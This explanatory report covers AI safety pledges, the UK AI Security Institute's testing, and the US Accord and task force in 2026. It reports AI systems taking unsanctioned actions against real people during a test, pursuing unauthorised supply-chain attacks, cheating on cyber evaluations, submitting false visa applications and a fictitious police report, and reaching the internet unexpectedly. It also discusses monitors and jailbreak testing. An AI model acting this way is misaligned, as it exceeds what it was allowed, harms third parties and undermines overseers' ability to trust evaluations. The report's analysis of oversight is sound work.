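In its original safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, regardless of what competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

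Anthropic mainly argued that the world could become less safe if the more careful developers paused while the others continued. The least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the old promise, with published roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

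The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company wouldn't remove the danger if a rival built an equally capable model three months later. Anthropic has also consistently asked for everyone to slow down together. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for this repeatedly.

But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals. A pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead will rarely apply to anyone in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether it had the lead.

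Anthropic's revision probably did not break the Seoul commitments on a literal reading, since the company explained the change publicly. But companies promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, and that promise had no exception for competition. If a company can set the promise aside by publicly explaining why, governments got less in Seoul than they announced.

### What a voluntary promise can achieve

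Promises like these have given companies and governments a common vocabulary. Before 2023, there was no standard name for a document that sets out a dangerous capability, the test for it and the response. Lawmakers can now refer to safety frameworks and expect companies to understand the term, and both California and the EU have built legal duties around such documents. Requiring something that twelve companies already publish is easier than inventing it in a statute. The best existing practices also weaken the claim that a stronger rule would be impossible to follow, because at least one company has usually already written down what the rule would require.

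Companies also sometimes show restraint when no law requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations because it was good at finding security flaws. A company gives up less with a limited release than with a pause, since it can keep developing the model and may still earn money from it.

A promise to stop development is different because a company's willingness to keep it depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Two companies might both prefer a world in which both pause. But if each expects the other to continue, each may break its promise, because pausing would mean losing customers, investors and researchers to a rival that builds the dangerous model anyway. A binding rule gives each company a reason to expect the other to stop, provided that it covers both of them and somebody can detect cheating. Some frameworks make the problem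 worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors, so one company's lower standard can become a reason for the next to lower its own.

### Can a court enforce the promise anyway?

In the United States, a company that breaks a voluntary promise to the public may have deceived consumers, which is illegal under federal law and the laws of many states. California makes this argument as part of its case against OpenAI, and it has worked against technology companies before. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled without paying a fine but accepted a legally binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC found that it had violated the order.

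Safety promises are harder to enforce through consumer-deception claims, which work best against specific statements of fact. If a company announces that outsiders tested a model before release and they didn't, a court can establish that the statement was false. It would struggle to do the same with a promise to pause "as appropriate", since the company can say it considered pausing and decided against it as inappropriate. A plaintiff may also have to show that the statement was likely to mislead consumers and mattered to their choices, and few people read a developer's safety framework before choosing a chatbot. Promises made to the White House or at a summit resemble advertising even less than those frameworks do.

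Pledges are also harder to enforce legally when companies revise them openly. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge, so a customer who signed up afterwards could hardly claim to have relied on it. The company might have had more legal trouble if it had left the pledge on its website and ignored it.

A state can punish a company for lying about its safety work, but this doesn't give it a general power to make the company keep its promises. Relying on deception law could also encourage lawyers to remove anything specific from the company's next framework. California's frontier AI law is more direct, because it lets the state seek a fine when a large developer violates its own framework. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Vague promises are therefore a problem under this law too.

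### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is a set of ten principles on AI, launched on 4 December 2026 when King Charles III hosted technology executives at Buckingham Palace. Work on the principles began in September with a meeting at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, and continued in confidential talks run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes discussion between Britain and the United States. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part.

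Most of the principles are broad. For example, AI must serve people and the environment, and should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Each principle has practical implications, some more concrete. For instance, if AI plays a part in a grave decision about someone's health or legal case, that person should be able to appeal to a human, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Developers and those who deploy their systems should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

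The passage closest to the Seoul commitments covers biological weapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that, according to the text, red lines in these areas will require international agreement. In Seoul the companies had at least promised to set their own thresholds.

It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* refers to signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles and none formally signed. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) supports Freedom Bunker's account, since it lists "participants" and no signatories. The foundation also states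 that its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

The principles don't require companies to report what they have done, and no organisation is responsible for assessing the companies. Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of success and require companies to publish it, perhaps within six months. The companies at the palace accepted no such requirement, so anyone checking in a year whether they have kept the principles will have to start with whatever they choose to publish.

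## What do government AI institutes do, and what can they not do?

None of these pledges came with an official to check them. The closest thing governments have built is the AI institute, which has the staff to test models but cannot give orders and generally needs the developer's permission to examine them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the world's best-funded government AI body, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI has done a lot with the access developers have given it, but in September 2026 it looked as if it might lose some of that access.

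### From taskforce to institute

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025) reports that they agreed to give government experts early access to their newest models for safety testing. This Russian-language account seems to be second-hand, but Sunak announced much the same promise at Bletchley Park that November.

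The experts first worked as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit, with £100 million of public money. Parliament did not have to pass a law, so the work could start quickly. By February 2024 the institute had hired 23 more researchers and begun testing models before release, according to the AI Security Institute's publication index, *Updates on AISI's work*. Two months later, Politico reported that most of the leading companies were still not giving it early access, so it cannot have been testing many models before release.

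AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by Britain's AI minister (Narayan, 2026). Its American counterpart, long known as CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That implies about $80 million a year for AISI, before the extra £120 million the British government promised in October 2026.

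In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A release from his department, DSIT, titled *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change.

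The institute has continued to work on loss of control under its new name. Kyle listed threats to human control among its subjects in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Since then AISI has published tests of whether models can copy themselves, whether they hide their abilities from evaluators and whether they would sabotage safety research. The change of name was mostly presentational, and it probably made the institute easier to defend to a new American administration that disliked talk of AI safety.

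### One evaluation, from access to aftermath

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos before its release. No law required Anthropic to provide that access. AISI gets models under voluntary agreements with the main developers, and its report on Mythos does not describe the terms.

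The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data, the flag. Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Each challenge tests a single skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. The testers gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

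Mythos was the first model to finish the simulation, completing all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With only ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for Mythos's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Three successes in ten are much better evidence that a model can now do this at all than of how often Mythos would succeed. The average number of steps is more informative than the success rate because it also counts the partial progress in the other seven attempts.

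AISI limited its conclusions about real networks because the simulation had no human defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would beat good defences. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. However, it got stuck on the office computers, so the test gave little evidence of its skill with industrial controls.

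A newer version of Mythos soon solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair argument against the most alarmed reactions to Mythos, but it doesn't contradict AISI, which had claimed only that Mythos could beat poorly defended systems.

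AISI published its findings with advice to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs. Ministers quickly issued their own warning. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that models could increasingly do work that used to require rare expertise. In *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the trade association TechUK connects the letter with AISI's finding that Mythos was far better at cyberattacks than any model AISI had tested before.

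AISI's result did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to a small group of trusted organisations, and it might have heard AISI's conclusions in private before deciding to do so. But it could legally have ignored them and released the model to everybody.

Unlike an AI institute, the US Department of Commerce can compel companies to act. Two months later, on 12 June, it used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US national from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended access to both, and the department lifted the ban less than three weeks later. On its face, the ban covered AISI's British testers, foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries.

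### Whose permission AISI needs

AISI needs a developer's consent to test a model before release, and since September 2026 it has apparently needed Washington's as well.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

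On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American testers had gone first.

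The disruption was short. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the testing followed work with the developers and the US government. Narayan did not list all the models, so it isn't clear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he acknowledged that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was.

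A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but the company could choose not to sell it there, or an American export ban could block the sale. People elsewhere could still use the model to attack Britain.

The agreements have another limit, which may matter more in the long run. They provide for testing before deployment, and some models are never deployed. The research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model with no planned release, and AISI had no right to examine it or even to know that it existed. A company can also use a new model internally for months, perhaps to write code for its successor, before outsiders test it ahead of release.

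AISI sees some of what happens inside companies. In July 2026 it described tests of the monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own AI systems at work. It had this access because the companies invited it, and a company with something embarrassing to hide would be the least likely to do so.

### Staff and secrets

The AI Security Institute also hires from the companies, and advertises its "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". It would be difficult to build such an institute otherwise, because most people who have worked on the largest models did so at a handful of companies. But employees who may want to return to their old company have a reason to avoid offending it.

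People have also moved from government to AI companies. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job, and recorded that he had met the company once, at the roundtable in May 2023. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the House of Commons science committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The chair also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack.

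The British government has mixed interests. On the day it renamed AISI, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. It therefore wants Anthropic's investment and products as well as an honest assessment of its models. None of this is evidence that AISI has softened a finding.

Outsiders could judge the institute's independence more easily if they could see everything it finds. At first it withheld detailed results and methods so that nobody could game the tests (techUK, 2024). By January 2025 it had tested 16 models but seldom published results, and rarely indicated whether companies had acted on them. It has since become much more open and now publishes many evaluations under the model's name, including some unflattering ones. On 28 September 2026, when Astra was already on the market, it reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned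 supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The AI Security Institute still says it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. That is a good reason in biology, where a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker, but a weaker one for withholding whether a company fixed a problem.

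AISI has disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents under its supervision took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A later post examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. A public institute running dangerous tests can lose control of a model just as a company can, so its tests also need outside checks. AISI said in October that it had changed its security and that some work remained.

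Parliament is the obvious body to check on AISI, but relations between the two have not been smooth. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute. AISI did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away, according to *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter of complaint from the committee's chair.

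### Why testing by consent has defenders

The first argument for this arrangement is speed. AISI was testing unreleased models within about nine months of Sunak's meeting with the chief executives. If ministers had waited for an act of Parliament, they might have had no results in 2024. A statute written in 2023 might well have specified tests that were too easy by 2025.

Defenders also argue that cooperation gives testers more than a legal demand would. A company that is compelled to cooperate may hand over only what the law specifies, while one that trusts the testers may also give them a version of the model without its usual refusals, explain how its safeguards work and help when something breaks. De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" with letting it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

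There is some evidence that this kind of work improves safety. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The testers still got past the protections of every system they tried. It is also unclear how much of the improvement AISI caused, because companies have their own reasons to make jailbreaks harder.

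The argument from talent is probably the best of the three. A regulator with strong powers but no staff who understand the models would struggle to know what to ask for. Narayan made this point in his October speech, using the example of Britain's factory inspectorate. Parliament's laws to protect child workers achieved little until 1833, when the state hired four inspectors to enforce them.

The example is good, though it also supports his critics. The four inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's permission. Britain has now hired far more than four AI experts, but it hasn't given them the right to enter AI companies without permission.

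Trust and legal power can coexist. Bank supervisors often talk informally with banks, which tend to cooperate partly because they know the supervisor could compel them. Compulsion would slow exchanges and involve more lawyers. But the events of September weaken the claim that goodwill is enough, since the loss of access had little to do with AISI's conduct.

### Advising ministers or advising a regulator

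AISI's place in government limits what it can do about a bad test result. If it finds that people with no training can use an unreleased model to make a dangerous pathogen, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but the developer decides whether to delay the release. Ministers can urge the company to wait or criticise it in public, but no British regulator has a general power to block a frontier model's release on safety grounds.

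The government has defended this position more than once. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". A hospital regulator, for example, would oversee AI in hospitals. In October 2025, Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a similar question about binding functions by describing the institute's commitment to scientific research. Regulation at the point of use works fairly well for a diagnostic tool but badly for AI used to make a pathogen, because the harmful use may be a crime in somebody's garage that no sector regulator supervises.

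Australia's plan would place an AI institute beside a new regulator. The institute could pass alarming results to officials who could enforce safety rules against the developer. The EU's AI Office combines evaluation and regulation, since it can demand information and evaluate a model itself.

An institute working alongside a regulator would have to work differently. AISI said in October 2024 that it had chosen the models from which it expected to learn most about the frontier, but a regulator needs evidence on every model the law covers. The institute's evidence would also have to withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers, and a result based on ten attempts at an undefended network would probably be easy to dispute. Developers might also share less if they expected an informal conversation to be used later in an enforcement case.

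Governments can reduce the last problem by limiting what an institute passes on, for example to formal test results and serious incidents. But if they limit it too much, the regulator is as uninformed as before. Australia has not yet published a draft law, so it is too early to say how its two bodies would share information.

### Institutes in other countries

AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government institutes compare their methods. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice for evaluations. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise that tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

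Agreeing on test methods is useful because two institutes can get different results from the same model if one gives it more computing time or better tools. It also gives developers less reason to complain about repeating the same test in every country, as Nick Clegg of Meta did in 2024. With shared methods, a small country could rely on a larger one's results.

AISI has separate agreements with several countries. Under a pact between the UK and Australia signed in May 2026, the two countries' institutes will share information about what frontier models can do and may exchange staff (DSIT, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Canada and Britain renewed a similar partnership in October and plan to work on compatible security standards and coordinated evaluations (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Great Britain*).

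None of these agreements gives an institute a right to another institute's model access. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share model access and test jointly, but the White House still asked companies to hold models back in 2026. CAISI's access is also voluntary. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

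The institutes need no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Institutes can examine such a model as thoroughly as they like, but usually only after its release, by which point nobody can recall it.

AISI found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. When AISI finds a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model, defenders may therefore have about half a year before a similar skill is free to download. A warning from AISI can help businesses that use this time, even if it doesn't bind developers.

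### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI has normally left policy to others. When it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the government said the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. Eleven months later, AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute posted the letter on 30 November, and Burnham quoted from it to a committee of MPs the same day.

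The directors' central claim is that, without a change of course, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They prefaced this by saying they believed it but "remain highly uncertain".

One reason they gave was that companies are increasingly using AI to build their next models. They said the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that these will be adequate for much more capable systems.

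In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. In July, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes it harder to know what those evaluations measured.

The evidence on recursive self-improvement is harder to assess from outside. Cyber tasks are a narrow field, and fast progress there need not mean that AI can run a research programme. The most relevant evidence is how companies use models internally, and AISI sees only what they agree to show it. The directors' uncertainty probably comes partly from this lack of access and partly from the ordinary difficulty of predicting technology.

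The directors wrote only that nobody has good evidence that the safety techniques will work, not that the techniques will fail. For an ordinary product, this would be a reason to do more testing. Many people would want the evidence before anyone builds a system that might escape human control, but whether they are right depends on how much risk a society should accept, which AISI's tests cannot settle.

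Burnham responded by calling for human control, transparency, independent oversight and measures to keep the technology from "bad actors". He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to reach an agreement on AI, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait for the group's leaders' summit in November of that year. On the day he spoke, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had itself decided to delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety.

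AISI proposes to contribute a set of technical standards. On 12 October it published an initial view of the practices that frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them. Earlier that day, Narayan had said that AISI would play a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. AISI cannot impose the standards, so they will be voluntary unless a legislature or regulator adopts them.

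Good standards could still make later rules easier to write. A rule to "keep test environments secure" is too vague to enforce, but a standard could specify that a test machine has no route to the internet, that someone checks this before each test, and that a monitor can shut the model down. A law or a contract could then refer to the standard, and a court might use it to judge whether a developer had been careless.

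Working with industry should help AISI avoid impractical requirements, but it also lets companies argue for whatever they already do. A developer that finds a recommended practice too expensive can decline to adopt it, and AISI may not find out unless the developer says so.

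## What has the US federal government done, and can its task force bind anyone?

Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so the US government has more direct power over them than the UK government does. Since 2023 it has imposed only one safety duty on them as a group, a reporting requirement that lasted about a year. Later federal safety measures have been voluntary, including the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The task force that President Trump created after the accord cannot bind anyone, although some of its members run agencies that can.

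### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where the president already has the legal power to do so. For that power, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents some control over industry for national defence.

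The Commerce Department used that law to make certain developers share key details about their models. By late January 2024, developers had started sending the department information, including safety test results, before releasing models to the public, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The requirement took about three months to set up, far less time than California's frontier AI law.

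Wilfully refusing a demand for information under the Act is a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. The duty was therefore a binding but narrow safeguard. Companies had to tell the government their test results but could release the model regardless of them. The department declined to name the companies covered, so outsiders could not check whether they complied. Industry groups complained that government review would slow innovation.

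Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress. Three days later he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Payne, 2025, *White House Executive Order*). Biden had required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). If that requirement had survived, officials might have known about the unreleased prototype that OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

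### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration had also set up a US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to test models. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are voluntary, so a company can end one without breaking any safety law, though doing so may displease the government.

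That month the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring large developers to pass a security review to be eligible for federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. CAISI would lead work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office to enforce them. The government could probably have introduced the contract condition faster than a general law, but the condition would have had little effect on a developer that did not want government work.

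Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April. The White House was later considering options that included a formal government review of new models before release, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*, which cited the New York Times. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. A White House spokesperson called the reports "speculation".

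The order that Trump signed in June created a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before their release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A developer that skips the process faces no penalty under the order.

Still, companies may find it hard to refuse. The export ban on Anthropic's newest models came in the same month, and the Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over autonomous weapons, as Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) recounts. Any company that exports its products or sells to the government has reasons to stay on good terms with it. Such pressure can work quickly, but it depends on what officials want at the time. Companies have no published standard to meet, and the public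 can't be sure that officials will apply the pressure for safety reasons.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign it.

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length. A model under test could find a route to the internet that its developer did not know about, much as OpenAI's models did in July.

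1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensures that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A monitor should notice the connection and cut it off.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the monitor works and make sure that somebody fixes any fault.
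3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. It might find that nobody had checked the test machines for internet access.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

This would be an improvement at many companies, since most of the safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied gave internal auditors no role. The promise on hacking also applies during training, so it covers models that a company never releases.

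The main weakness is that every layer is inside the company or hired by it. The reports go to the board, and no layer requires the company to publish them or send them to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and ask it to check weak controls. The four layers also don't include a promise to stop if a model is too dangerous, which companies had made in Seoul.

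Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but set no date. A company that ignores the Accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. If it falsely claims to have complied, it could also face a deception case like California's.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The task force he announced on 4 October is therefore called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

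Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs the task force. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and is a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

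The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The Hindustan Times, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, reports that the task force will treat industry as the main manager of AI risks. It will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". With that brief, the task force is unlikely to propose a new regulator.

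Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord, while Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

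The task force has 120 days to give Trump its own report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or on 12 February if they run from the adoption of the charter. Little would happen if it were late, since the charter allows the work to continue beyond 120 days or move to a government agency. Trump can ignore the recommendations. Any duty on companies would need a new law, or an agency willing to apply an existing one more broadly.

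### Is incident reporting mandatory?

In mid-October several news outlets reported that the US government now required AI companies to report incidents. The reports were prompted by another case involving Anthropic, in which one of its models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. A model had also reported a fictitious murder to the Philadelphia police, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

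The Super Intelligence Force responded in a statement that notifying the government and repairing the damage were not optional, and that delays would "not be tolerated". It called reporting a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* described this as a new requirement, but noted that nobody had explained how the government would monitor compliance or what sanctions it might impose.

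There is no sign of a law behind the statement. The White House said the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its meeting that week, according to Bloomberg. On 17 October Clayton used the visa case to explain why the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, which suggests that reporting was not yet required. The White House's December statement on the Accord, as Reuters reported it, added deadlines for audits and controls but none for reporting incidents.

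No federal law appears to specifically require frontier developers to report incidents with their models. A developer that doesn't report an incident may anger the administration and may break a state law such as California's, but the task force cannot fine it.

Anthropic told the State Department and published a report, which suggests that companies sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents even when no federal rule requires it. But Anthropic detected the incidents only in late September, about four months after the first application, so a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have made no difference during those months. To learn of such incidents sooner, the government would also have to require companies to monitor their models during tests.

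### The deadlines agreed in December

On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six signatories (SpaceX, xAI's parent company, represented Musk's business). The White House then announced the first dates for carrying out the Accord, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

| Deadline | What each company is supposed to do | If it misses the date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | No stated penalty; a false claim to have hired an auditor could be illegal deception |
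| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models accessing systems in unexpected ways | No stated penalty; outsiders could see that the announcement was missing |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | No stated penalty; outsiders might never know |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | No stated penalty, and arguably no broken promise |

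The last entry reflects the White House's wording, as quoted by CNA. The companies "committed" to having the standards but only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company could miss the date and say it had tried.

The dates are still useful. Before 3 December, a signatory could always say it was working on the Accord, but by February a journalist can ask it to name its auditor. The task force's report is due within two weeks of the January deadline, so it could include a list of the companies that met the deadline. Clayton could probably put more pressure on companies by publishing that list than by repeating that delay is intolerable.

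Companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to audit, which is a slightly odd order. An auditor might help write good standards, but would then be less independent when judging whether they were adequate.

### Enforcing the laws that already exist

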